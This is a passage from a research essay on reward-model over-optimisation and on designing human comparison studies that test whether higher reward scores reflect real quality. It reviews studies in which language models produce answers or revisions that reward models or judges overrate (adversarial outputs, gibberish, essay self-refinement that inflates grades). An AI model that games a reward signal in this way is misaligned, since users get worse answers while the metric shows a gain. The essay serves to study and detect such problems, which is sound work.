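The length penalty may just have been too strong. Wang and colleagues chose its strength in 150-step trials, where the penalty kept answers near their original length, but over 600 steps it made them much shorter. Another risk, described in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), is that correcting one bias redirects optimisation to others. When the corrected bias is length, the paper lists sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements.

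In the last row, taking the lower score raised the gold reward and nearly halved the capture index, but the judges rated the answers worse. That drop in judged quality is uncertain, because there were only two runs and their results were quite different. Still, a smaller gap between score and gold reward does not guarantee better answers.

Scoring some answers with the gold reward during training worked better. When Wang and colleagues scored a random 20% of answers this way and penalized those with a lot of unsupported reward, the judged figure rose to 71.4%. Scoring every answer this way raised it to 75.7%.

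### Answers that are visibly bad

So far, deciding whether a score was too high has required some measure of quality, but sometimes the fault is obvious. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained language models to produce bad answers that leading reward models would score highly. People who didn't know where the answers came from compared 50 pairs for each of three reward models, and judged the higher-scoring answer worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that leading reward models, including the two that Wang and colleagues used as gold, can give text that isn't language higher scores than good answers.

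We can tell that these scores are wrong without a careful human study. But they were given to answers that are no longer sound, whereas a content-preserving rewrite of a sound answer is still sound. A reward model could stop making these obvious errors and still give too many points for headings.

Bukharin and colleagues also looked at answers from ordinary over-optimisation, and people judged the higher-scoring answer worse in only 18% to 24% of pairs. Many of these answers were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. They are much closer to what a rewrite test produces, and readers can't tell from a casual look whether quality fell.

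Adding about 1,000 of the visible failures to a reward model's training data, each marked as the worse answer in a pair, let later optimisation run for two to three times as many steps before the benefit disappeared, as measured by automatic judges. In a separate test with a gold reward model, the best quality reached during training improved only slightly.

### When the gold reward is wrong too

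If a gold reward model's score is quality plus an error *F*, the backed share that an experimenter measures is

$$\frac{\Delta Q + \Delta F}{\Delta R}$$

In the honey example, the reward gain was 0.8 and the quality gain 0.2, so the true share is 0.25. If the gold model also overrates the flat, assured tone by 0.4, the measured share is 0.75, which hides most of the gap between reward and quality. If it underrates that tone by 0.2, the measured share is 0.

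Wang and colleagues' gold models may share errors with the reward models under test, because they labelled the training data and are also built on Qwen and Llama models. The two gold models' scores have a correlation of 0.925, but this is weak evidence that both are right, because the same developers trained them in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' mistakes coincide more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. Choosing a stronger gold model therefore doesn't make its errors independent of the reward models' errors.

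We know some of the errors in these two gold models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested both and three other reward models. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. Adding such an admission to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A rewrite that makes an answer sound more certain could therefore raise its score from both the reward model and the gold model, and the gain would look like a real improvement in quality.

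For length, the gold reward may err in the opposite direction, by penalising long answers. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the usual bias towards long answers, now penalised them. Some even scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Wang and colleagues present it as a strength that their gold reward doesn't favour length, since the shorter answer won 55.6% of their training pairs. If it actually penalises length, some of the 14% to 30% that they associate with length is due to error in the gold models.

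Formatting is also uncertain, because style can still mislead at least one of the gold models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the gold models, reports results on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of the better and the worse answer. The Qwen-based model was right on 91.9% of the easiest comparisons and 70.1% of the hardest.

Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against three language-model judges from other families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of the pairs they decided. This agreement makes a major fault in the gold reward unlikely on ordinary answers, but it is weaker evidence against a bias toward firm wording, which the judges may share. Bukharin and colleagues' annotators rated the higher-scoring answer worse in 83% of pairs for one reward model, while a language-model judge with 405 billion parameters rated it worse in only 24%.

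## Designing the human comparison

A stronger reward model or a language-model judge may share the errors of the reward model under test, so measuring quality eventually requires human raters. The raters read an original and its rewrite without knowing which is which, and say which is better. If the rewrite raised the score by 0.8, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts they will choose it 69% of the time.

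A result near 50% is the hardest to interpret. The new presentation may have made no difference to readers, the raters may have clicked without reading, or the study may have been too small to detect a real preference. Most of the design work goes into distinguishing these explanations.

### Before anyone reads a pair

The experimenter first writes down what "better" means. For the honey answers, it might mean "better for someone who has a jar of solid honey and wants to know whether to eat it". Defining it in advance prevents arguments after the results are in, such as whether a pleasant tone counts. If only factual accuracy matters, overall preference is the wrong thing to measure.

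The pairs should include only rewrites that passed the content check, and should cover the whole range of reward gains, including some near zero and some negative. One could take 100 pairs from each of four bands: below 0, 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1, and above 1. Using only the largest gains can show whether readers like those rewrites, but not whether their preference grows with the score.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, mentions sampling more heavily where the systems' outputs differ, to reduce the number of judgements needed. Sampling more pairs with large reward gains makes sense here too, because a large gain predicts a preference far from 50%, which is easier to test. The averages then need weighting. If 60% of all rewrites gain between 0 and 0.5, that band should get 60% of the weight, however many of its pairs the raters saw.

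Before seeing any results, the experimenter should set the number of pairs, the treatment of ties and the rule for excluding careless raters. Each choice can change the result by more than the effect under study.

### What the raters see and answer

The FDA's 2000 guidance *E10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* explains why trials hide who gets which treatment. Patients who know they are on the active drug may report better results because they expect to benefit. A rater who knows which answer is the "improved" version may prefer it for the same reason. So raters see both versions without labels and in the same font, with headings displayed as headings rather than raw symbols.

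Even if the versions are unlabeled, raters may recognize a rewrite because it is full of headings. The experimenter can ask raters at the end which versions they thought were the rewrites. If they guess right much more than half the time, the experimenter should report that with the results.

The order of the two versions should be random for each pair, so that a habit of choosing the first answer doesn't look like a preference for one version. Including a few pairs of identical answers measures that habit directly. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave identical pairs to language-model judges and found almost no preference for either position, but human raters need to be tested separately.

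Raters should be able to call a tie, since many versions with the same content will be equally good. How ties are counted can change the result a lot. Suppose that in 400 pairs with a reward gain of 0.8, raters choose the rewrite 120 times and the original 96 times, and call 184 ties. If the ties are dropped, the rewrite wins 56% of the time and the backed share is 0.28. If each tie counts as half a choice for each version, the rewrite gets 53% and the backed share is 0.15.

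Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards ties because they don't help to detect which of two systems is better. *TextSeal* (2026) tests whether readers notice a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in an AI system's choice of words), and it keeps ties because a tie is evidence that readers can't tell the versions apart. A rewrite test measures how much quality changed, so it should keep them too. Counting each tie as half a win for each version imitates what raters would do if they had to choose and flipped a coin.

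Before the overall choice, raters say which version is more accurate, which is more useful and which is easier to read, again with ties allowed. Most accuracy ratings should be ties, because the two versions make the same claims. If raters often call the rewrite more accurate, either the content check missed a change or the presentation is swaying them, and someone should reread those pairs.

Asking the narrow questions first may lead raters to give weight to things they would otherwise have ignored, and so change their overall choice. To test for this, the experimenter can give a random quarter of the raters only the overall question.

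### Who judges, and for how long

The person who asked is usually not an expert, so lay raters are well suited to judge whether an answer is readable and useful. A food scientist may find the two honey answers equally clear because she already knows what they say.

Lay raters are worse than experts at judging accuracy. This matters less here than in an ordinary comparison, because the experimenter has already checked that the claims match. But judging usefulness can also take subject knowledge. If a rewrite of an answer about a drug moves the one important warning into the middle of a list, a pharmacist is more likely than a patient to see the harm. A reasonable compromise is to have lay raters judge every pair and experts judge a random subset of the questions where a misreading could hurt someone.

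The experimenter must also choose how much time to allow raters for each pair. Quick judgements resemble how people read chat answers, while slow ones, made with access to sources, better reflect the answer's quality. Slow judgements also cost more, because 400 pairs take under 7 hours at one minute each and about 67 hours at ten. An experimenter who can afford both should assign the time limit at random. If only the quick group prefers the rewrite, that preference may disappear when people read carefully.

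### Three kinds of control pair

Control pairs go in among the real ones, and raters shouldn't be able to pick them out.

Some of the rewrites shown to raters should come from the same rewriter but leave the reward unchanged. Raters may like anything this rewriter produces, perhaps because it corrects small slips. Suppose they prefer these rewrites to the originals 53% of the time, and also prefer the ones that gained 0.8 points 53% of the time. The higher reward then came with no increase in preference. The backed share of the high-scoring rewrites is still 0.15, since raters did like them slightly better than the originals. But raters liked the other rewrites just as much and the reward didn't rise for those, so it isn't tracking what raters liked.

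Other control pairs contain a planted error. One version is a sound answer and the other is a copy with a single mistake, such as advice to put the honey jar in the freezer to make it runny. These pairs measure attention. If a fraction *g* of judgements are random clicks, and attentive raters choose the rewrite with probability *p*, then

$$\text{observed preference} = 0.5\,g + (1 - g)\,p$$

If raters clicked at random 84% of the time, a true preference of 69% would appear as 53%. Their inattention would then look like a gap between reward and quality, even if the reward model were exactly right about the rewrites. Including some pairs in which one answer contains a planted error can detect this problem. Such raters would choose the sound answer only 58% of the time, even if they caught the error whenever they were paying attention. If raters instead choose it 90% of the time, at most 20%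 of their clicks are random, and correcting for that much inattention would raise 53% to just under 54%.

Raters who catch factual errors may still fail to notice clearer writing, so the study also needs pairs that make the same claims but in which one version is known to be clearer. For example, an experimenter could take an answer about a burnt hand that opens with advice to use cold water, and move that advice to the fourth paragraph. The experimenter can check that the version that opens with it is clearer by timing how long a separate group of readers takes to find the first thing to do. If raters have no preference between these two versions either, their lack of preference between the original and the rewrite is not evidence about their quality.

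A study that claims to rule out a small gain in quality needs some controls with a planted difference about that small. Soumik included answers cut off partway, and the language-model judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Any attentive rater would pass that test, so passing it doesn't show that a rater can detect a small difference.

Drug regulators require the same kind of evidence. The draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. Without it, two treatments look more alike than they are, so the trial is more likely to declare them equivalent by mistake. A trial to show that one treatment is better doesn't have this problem, because sloppy measurement makes a difference harder to show. The draft favours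 adding a placebo group where ethics allow, since a drug known to work should beat the placebo. In a rewrite study, the planted errors and the known gains in clarity serve the same purpose as that comparison.

### Putting both gains in one unit

The prediction of 69% assumes that one point of reward reflects the same strength of preference in these raters as in the people whose choices trained the reward model. This could be wrong if the new raters are less decisive or have different tastes, or if the developer rescaled the scores.

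The remedy is to have the same raters also compare ordinary pairs, meaning two independent answers to the same question. The experimenter then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to their choices, with the score difference multiplied by an adjustable slope, *k*. The slope is how much human preference one point of reward buys, in log-odds. The log-odds of a preference rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and 0.8 at 69%. For a rewrite with reward gain Δ*R* that raters choose at rate *p*,

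$$\text{backed share} = \frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{k\,\Delta R}$$

Suppose *k* is 1, so the original prediction stands, and raters choose the rewrite in 53% of 400 pairs. The 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 58%, or a little narrower with many ties. The log-odds of 53% are 0.12, so the backed share is 0.12/0.8 = 0.15. Applying the same formula to the ends of the interval gives a range from about −0.1 to 0.4. Readers may therefore have gained nothing, or even lost slightly, but it is very unlikely that as much as half the reward gain was deserved.

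If these raters choose the higher-scoring answer only 62% of the time on ordinary pairs with a score difference of 0.8, then *k* is about 0.61, and the same 53% gives a backed share of 0.25. Without the ordinary pairs, the experimenter would have blamed the rewrites for a weakness in the scores, or in the raters, that affects every kind of answer.

The result is therefore relative, comparing the quality gain per point of reward on rewrites with that on ordinary answers. In the invented example where the backed share was 0.8 among ordinary answers and 0.2 among rewrites, a calibrated study would give about 0.25.

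Lay raters can distort this ratio. Ordinary answers differ in their facts, and raters who can't spot the errors will choose the better answer less often. That flattens the slope and makes the share for rewrites look larger. An experimenter can avoid this by telling raters which claims in the ordinary pairs are false. Inattention also flattens the slope, so a *k* fitted on the same raters already accounts for random clicks, and the experimenter shouldn't correct for them again.

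The estimate of the slope *k* is also uncertain, by roughly ±0.22 with 400 ordinary pairs whose scores differ by about one point. This hardly matters for a share of 0.15, which could become 0.12 or 0.19, but a share of 1 could become 0.8 (a small gap) or 1.3 (no gap). The simplest way to include both sources of error is to resample the questions at random many times, recalculate the share each time, and report the range that holds the middle 95%.

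If the reward gains vary from pair to pair, the experimenter should fit a curve to the rewrites as well, with a constant term for the effect of being rewritten. The slope then shows whether readers' preference grows with the reward gain, and the constant measures how much they prefer this rewriter's versions when the score doesn't change.

### How many pairs

The number depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. These figures assume that every judgement is independent, and they treat a choice as one version or the other:

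| Aim | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Fix the preference rate to about 10 points either way | 100 |
| Fix it to 5 points either way | 385 |
| Show that the preference is below the predicted 69%, if it is really 53% | 95 |
| Show that it is above 50%, if it is really 53% | 2,900 |
| Show that it lies between 45% and 55%, if it is really 50% | 860 |
| Show that it lies between 45% and 55%, if it is really 52% | 1,720 |

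(The third and fourth rows give a 90% chance of success, the last two an 80% chance.)

Fewer than 100 pairs are enough to show that the score overstates the quality gain in this example, but showing that readers have practically no preference takes many hundreds. Many experimenters need only the first claim. The gap is also easiest to demonstrate when the reward gain is large. A gain of 0.2 predicts that readers will prefer the rewrite only 55% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% takes over a thousand judgements.

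The fourth row uses Lee's formula for comparing two systems, which requires about 2.63/δ² judgements, not counting ties, where δ is the distance of the true preference from one half. He suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In his example, one system wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, so the full study needs about 731. But an estimate from 50 judgements has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The true preference could be 70%, which would need only 66 judgements, or exactly 50%, in which case there would be no preference to detect. In a rewrite study, it is safer to base the sample size on the reward model's prediction. A pilot is still useful for checking whether raters understand the questions.

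Past studies have mostly been small. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites an earlier survey in which the median human evaluation covered 100 texts and only 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examines the most common design at a large language-technology conference, three raters on 100 items. If raters and items vary as much as in typical datasets, that design can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale.

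Papers still draw large conclusions from small human checks. Two annotators compared 30 pairs and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, which Soumik takes as confirmation that formatting gives no real advantage in readability. Even if all 60 judgements were independent, the true preference could be as high as about 70%.

### Showing that there is no difference

A test that finds no difference does not show that there is none. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, gives an example in which two groups of 15 people report their mood. The averages differ by 0.32 points, and the usual test finds no significant difference (p = 0.42). But the smallest difference that the researchers in the example care about is half a point, and the 90% interval for the difference, from −0.99 to 0.35, includes differences larger than that. With 200 people in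 each group and the same averages, the difference is clearly not zero, and the data narrowly rule out a difference of half a point or more (p = 0.048).

The standard method is two one-sided tests. The experimenter chooses a margin in advance, such as 45% to 55%, then tests separately whether the data rule out a preference of 55% or more and a preference of 45% or less. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the preference counts as equivalent to no preference. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The European Medicines Agency asks for the 95% interval in its draft, which would raise the number of pairs from 860 to about 1,050.

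In the example with 400 pairs, the 90% interval runs from 49% to 57%. It includes both 50% and values above 55%, so the study hasn't settled whether readers prefer the rewrite. But the interval ends far below 69%, so the reward model overrated the rewrite either way. Reporting only "no significant preference" would leave out this overrating, which is the most useful finding.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale for translation quality, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. It justifies the 3-point margin as about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between annotators. Both are sensible yardsticks, but they describe the spread of the scores, not how large a loss in quality would matter to a reader. In its draft, the European Medicines Agency asks for a margin justified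 by what matters to patients, and warns against picking an arbitrary one because a trial of feasible size can meet it.

For rewrites, the backed share gives a meaningful way to set the margin. With a reward gain of 0.8 and a slope of 1, a 55% preference corresponds to a share of 0.25. To show only that less than half of this gain is backed, a 10-point margin and about 215 pairs are enough. With a reward gain of 0.2, a 55% preference would mean that the score was exactly right, so a 5-point margin would be useless.

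*TextSeal* shows how an equivalence test works on real preferences and where it can mislead. Three raters compared watermarked and plain answers to each of 6,000 questions in five languages. A majority preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the plain one 620 times, and the remaining 79% of comparisons counted as ties. The test allowed a difference of up to 5 percentage points between the two versions' shares of all comparisons. Four languages passed. Arabic, where preferences split 201 to 181 in 1,000 pairs, failed because its confidence interval reached 5.2 points, even though the ordinary test had found no significant difference there either (p = 0.33).

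Readers of such results should check whether a margin in points applies to the difference between the two shares or to the preference rate. *TextSeal* applies its 5-point margin to the difference. When ties count as halves, this corresponds to preference rates from 47.5% to 52.5%, a range half as wide as 45% to 55%.

The Japanese answers passed the equivalence test, but all three raters agreed on only 17% of the pairs. In 224 of the 1,000 pairs, each rater gave a different verdict, and these too counted as ties. Such splits may mean the answers were equally good, but raters who click at random would also produce many of them. Only control pairs can distinguish the two explanations.

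The experimenter should measure agreement between raters on the control pairs, where one answer contains a planted error. Low agreement about which answer contains the error is a sign of a bad study. Raters may also disagree when they compare an original with its rewrite, but if the two are equally good, even careful raters have no reason to agree.

### When 400 judgements are worth 100

The sample sizes above count independent judgements. Two raters who judge the same pair tend to agree, because they are reacting to the same texts, and one rater's judgements resemble each other because they reflect one person's taste. Both kinds of repetition make the result less certain than the count suggests. A good approximation is

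$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (a-1)\,\rho_{\text{question}} + (b-1)\,\rho_{\text{rater}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of judgements, *a* is the number per question and *b* is the number per rater. One ρ term is the correlation between judgements that share a question, and the other is the correlation between judgements that share a rater.

Suppose 10 raters make 400 judgements on 100 questions, so that each question gets 4 judgements and each rater makes 40. If the correlation is 0.3 between judgements on the same question and 0.05 between judgements by the same rater, the denominator is 1 + 0.9 + 1.95 = 3.85, and the 400 judgements give as much information as about 104 independent ones. The interval around 53% widens from 5 points either way to almost 10.

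Judgements by the same rater are less correlated than judgements on the same question, but they reduce the effective sample size more because each rater judges so many pairs. With a correlation of 0.05, ten raters can never provide the equivalent of more than 200 independent judgements, however many pairs they judge. Lee calculates that detecting a preference of 55% takes 1,051 independent judgements, and that in the extreme case where every judgement has a correlation of just 0.001 with every other, no number would be enough. Repeated prompts made almost no difference in the public chat comparisons he analysed, because few prompts came up twice. Repetition matters more in a rewrite study with a fixed set of questions and a small team of raters.

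New questions and new raters therefore usually add more than further judgements from the same ones. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depends on the measure. More items help every measure, and some could benefit from as many as 100 ratings per item. For a preference rate, about three raters per pair are enough to measure agreement, and the rest of the budget is better spent on more pairs. For the analysis, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends mixed-effects models, which estimate how much raters and items vary and widen the interval accordingly.

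Independent raters are expensive, so researchers may want a language model to do most of the judging. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether that is justified. At least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as the missing person did, with a small allowance in the model's favor because it is cheaper. If the model succeeds against at least half the people, it may replace them.

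For a rewrite study, the test examples should be pairs of originals and rewrites, since a model that judges ordinary answers well may still favour headings, as the reward model does. Even then, 100 examples are too few to detect a small bias. A judge that favours rewrites by 5 percentage points could pass the test, and at a reward gain of 0.8 that bias alone would add about 0.25 to the backed share, which is more than the 0.15 in the example.

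### What each result permits

If raters miss the planted errors or don't prefer the clearer controls, inattention could explain why they show no preference between rewrites and originals, or a weaker preference for the rewrites than predicted. Neither result would then be evidence of a gap between reward and quality. A clear preference for the originals would still be evidence, because random clicks don't consistently favour either version when the order is random.

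When the controls do work, the possible results for a reward gain of 0.8, with a slope of 1 and a prediction of 69%, are these:

| Raters' preference for the rewrite | Example, with 95% interval | What one can say |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as predicted | 69% of 400 pairs (64% to 74%) | Readers value the new presentation about as much as the score implies. The study found no gap for this kind of rewrite. |
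| Rises less than predicted | 58% of 400 pairs (53% to 63%) | Readers gain something, but the score overstates it. The backed share is about 0.4, with a range from 0.2 to 0.7. |
| Stays flat | 50% of 900 pairs (47% to 53%) | Any change in quality is smaller than the margin, and nearly all the reward gain is error. With an interval that reached outside the margin, one could say only that the study found no preference. |
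| Falls | 44% of 400 pairs (39% to 49%) | The reward model favours the version that readers find worse. The backed share is about −0.3. |
| Rises, but accuracy and usefulness do not when raters have time to check them | 69% overall, with accuracy and usefulness both near 50% | Raters like the rewrite more. That is a gain in quality only if the definition fixed at the start counts easier or pleasanter reading. Otherwise the presentation may have swayed the raters along with the reward model. |

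## What human comparisons have found

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to the design just described. They tested five attributes of AI answers: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). For each attribute, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o add the attribute to an answer and then remove it, as in RATE. Raters and reward models compared the two rewrites.

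Three people judged each pair and could call a tie. For every attribute except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 people to make 300 judgements, so hardly anyone judged more than one pair. These raters spent about four minutes each on the task and had to justify their choice in writing. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, and three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. They could presumably tell which version was meant to be vague, and in their paper they treat a preference for it as a clear flaw, so their judgements are less independent.

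The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and all learned from the same preference dataset, so they may well share errors. On average they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, but the attributes differed greatly:

| Attribute added | People chose it | Reward models scored it higher | Disagreement with the human majority | Pairs with unanimous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
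| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% | 14 of 89 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% | 29 of 91 |
| Vagueness | under 25% | about 61% | over 50% | 56 of 98 |
| List structure | about 89.5% | 89.5% | 13% to 15% | 40 of 95 |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less | 41% | 19 of 85 |

(The percentages leave out pairs with no majority for either version. The human figure for vagueness, the disagreement figure for length and the whole last column are worked out from other numbers in the paper.)

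People preferred the version with lists as often as the reward models scored it higher. They usually chose the shorter version, while the reward models scored the longer one higher in most pairs. They also usually chose the version without jargon, while the reward models scored the version with jargon higher in about half the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These language models chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. An experimenter who used one of them in place of human raters could therefore mistake a gain from flattery for a gain in quality, even though the reward models in this study didn't overrate flattery.

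### When raters have no preference

The disagreement rate of 39.4% may overstate how often the reward models were wrong. If people are indifferent between two versions, each vote is random, and so is the majority of three. Any model will then disagree with the majority half the time, even if it scores every answer's quality correctly.

On the sycophancy pairs, people chose the flattering version about half the time. All three raters agreed on 19 of 85 pairs, close to the 21 or so expected if they had chosen at random. The reward models scored the flattering version higher at a similar rate. Their 41% disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

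The difference between the two preference rates is more informative than the disagreement rate, because random choices average out over many pairs. The difference is 26 percentage points for length, 27 for jargon and close to zero for lists and sycophancy. But the two rates can match even when the choices differ on individual pairs, so the disagreement rate is still useful where people have a clear preference.

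Jargon is such a case. People chose the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 47.5%. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed with people on about 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). They actually disagreed on more than 50%, so a higher score for a jargon-filled answer was no sign that people liked that particular answer more. A model that always chose the plain version would have disagreed with people on only 20.9% of pairs.

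The results for length are harder to interpret. Raters were unanimous on 14 of 89 pairs, fewer than the 22 expected from random votes. Tie votes may explain this, because a pair with two votes for one version and one tie probably doesn't count as unanimous. Raters may also have been careless, and the study's listed quality controls don't include pairs with a planted error. Still, the longer version won only 30 of the 89 pairs, which is too few to be chance (the 95% interval is 24% to 44%). Raters seem to have weakly preferred the shorter version, and majority voting exaggerates weak preferences. If every rater chose the longer version 39% of the time, it would win about 34% of the majorities.

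### A small advantage, chosen every time

Comparing preference rates can also mislead, because a reward model always ranks the same pair the same way, while people's choices vary. Suppose that headings add 0.2 to the score of every answer. The reward model then scores the version with headings higher in 100% of pairs, but under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.2 corresponds to only 55% of raters choosing that version. If 55% do, the reward model's scores are correct, even though the two rates differ by 45 points.

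This is a problem for Soumik's comparison of plain prose with markdown, a simple way of marking headings, bullet points and bold text. Two people and five language-model judges compared the same 30 pairs:

| Who judged | Chose the formatted version |
|---|---|
| Two people | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |

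Soumik concludes that every judge except GPT-4o is biased towards formatting. That may be true, but if the formatted version is slightly better, a judge that correctly identified it every time would produce the same numbers. The judges could have called a tie and mostly didn't, which shows only that they treated the difference as large enough to pick a winner. To settle the question, we'd need to know how strongly a judge favours the formatted version, which we can learn from a reward gain but not from a verdict alone.

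The judges' preference also depended on the topic. Over a larger set of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted version every time for mathematical and factual questions. For creative writing, it had no overall preference, while GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Soumik acknowledges that this is roughly what one would expect if the judges were responding to how useful formatting is.

The human evidence is too limited to check this. One of the two raters was Soumik, and the two agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as expected by chance. One rater chose the formatted version 63% of the time and the other 50%. A third volunteer picked the first answer in all 30 pairs, and Soumik excluded those judgements.

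The same objection doesn't apply to the results for the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. A model that reliably picked the version most people like would have exaggerated people's preferences, choosing the plain version in nearly all the jargon pairs and the shorter one in most of the length pairs. The reward models instead chose the plain and shorter versions less often than people did.

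We can't calculate a backed share from these results, because the paper reports how often adding the attribute raised the score, but not by how much. For length, the share is probably negative, since adding length usually raised the score while people usually preferred the shorter version.

But some of the edits changed content, so the whole gap should not be attributed to presentation. The paper's example of a vague answer also replaces ordinary paragraphs with a list of eight headed points, and the list may have raised its reward score. The jargon result is the least confounded, but its sample rewrite still adds a claim about how the body breaks down fat.

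### Where the taste for jargon may have come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%.

Yet when GPT-4o had added jargon to an answer, people preferred the version without it in about four out of five pairs. The two results are compatible if technical terms tend to come with real expertise in ordinary answers but not in GPT-4o's rewrites. That would be a case of causal Goodhart. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that raters notice an attribute more when the two answers differ in little else.

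They also measured how strongly the amount of an attribute correlated with choices in the edited pairs. Averaged over the five attributes, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. They take this as a sign that the models rely too much on these attributes. The human average is hard to interpret, though, because it combines lists, which people liked, with jargon and vagueness, which they disliked. The small average therefore doesn't mean that people barely cared about any of the attributes.

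### A repair and its side effect

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to add a given attribute to the worse answer in training pairs where neither answer had it, so the answer with the attribute was always the wrong choice. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute, sometimes mixed with ordinary chat examples.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the preference rates fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. These are the changes for each attribute, in percentage points:

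| Attribute | Change in how often the reward models scored it higher | Change in disagreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. For length, the reward models moved much closer to people's overall preference rate, but disagreement barely fell, perhaps because many of the human majorities were very narrow.

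The repair can create a new mismatch with people, as it did for lists. Before it, the reward models chose lists as often as people did, but afterwards they chose them about ten points less often than people. This was predictable, because the new training pairs teach a reward model to penalise the attribute whether or not readers like it. A developer should therefore compare the reward model with people first and repair only the attributes that readers dislike.

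The same rewriting instructions produced the new training pairs and the test pairs, so we don't know whether the repaired models would detect vagueness or jargon that a different rewriter added.

### Revising again and again for a judge

In the comparisons so far, each answer had only one version with the attribute, and nobody had chosen it for its score. An earlier study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), applied more optimization pressure to 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a language model graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy revised it. This cycle ran five times.

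The experiment was run separately with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in four variants that differed in how much of the earlier exchange was shown to each copy. This gave 92 series of revisions per model. Three people graded each essay using the same rubric as the judge, and nobody graded two essays from the same series. The 23 graders had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and had passed a trial round on essays of known quality.

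People and the GPT-3.5 judge gave the original essays similar grades. Over the rounds of revision, the judge's grades climbed well above people's, and people's grades fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which both sets of grades kept rising. On the other parts, people's grades either stopped improving after the first revision or fell towards the end.

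The printed examples show that the revisions didn't preserve content. In one, a student tells how he learned to lead a choral speaking team, and ends with the team reaching the top three. The judge asked for deeper reflection, so the next version added two sentences about trust, motivation and collaboration after that ending, and the grade for depth rose from 7 to 9. The following revision left the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered the grade for depth to 8 and the grade for detail from 9 to 7, which suggests that single grades are too noisy to mean much.

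Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, and these grades stayed close to people's. When the two copies saw different amounts of the exchange, the gap between the judge's grades and people's was no longer statistically significant. So the inflated grades depended partly on the exchange. This result may not apply to reward models, which normally score a finished answer without a history of feedback and revisions.

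With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and human grades rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. The later markdown comparison does not support this as a general rule, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments were furthest from people's and those of the older GPT-4o were closest.

Later studies also made the cause of a higher score easier to find. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and scored the results with trained reward models instead of a judge with a written rubric. Wang and colleagues followed the gap through 600 steps of training, but measured it with other reward models instead of people. The essay study is still useful because people graded every stage of the revision.

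### Writing to fool an essay scorer

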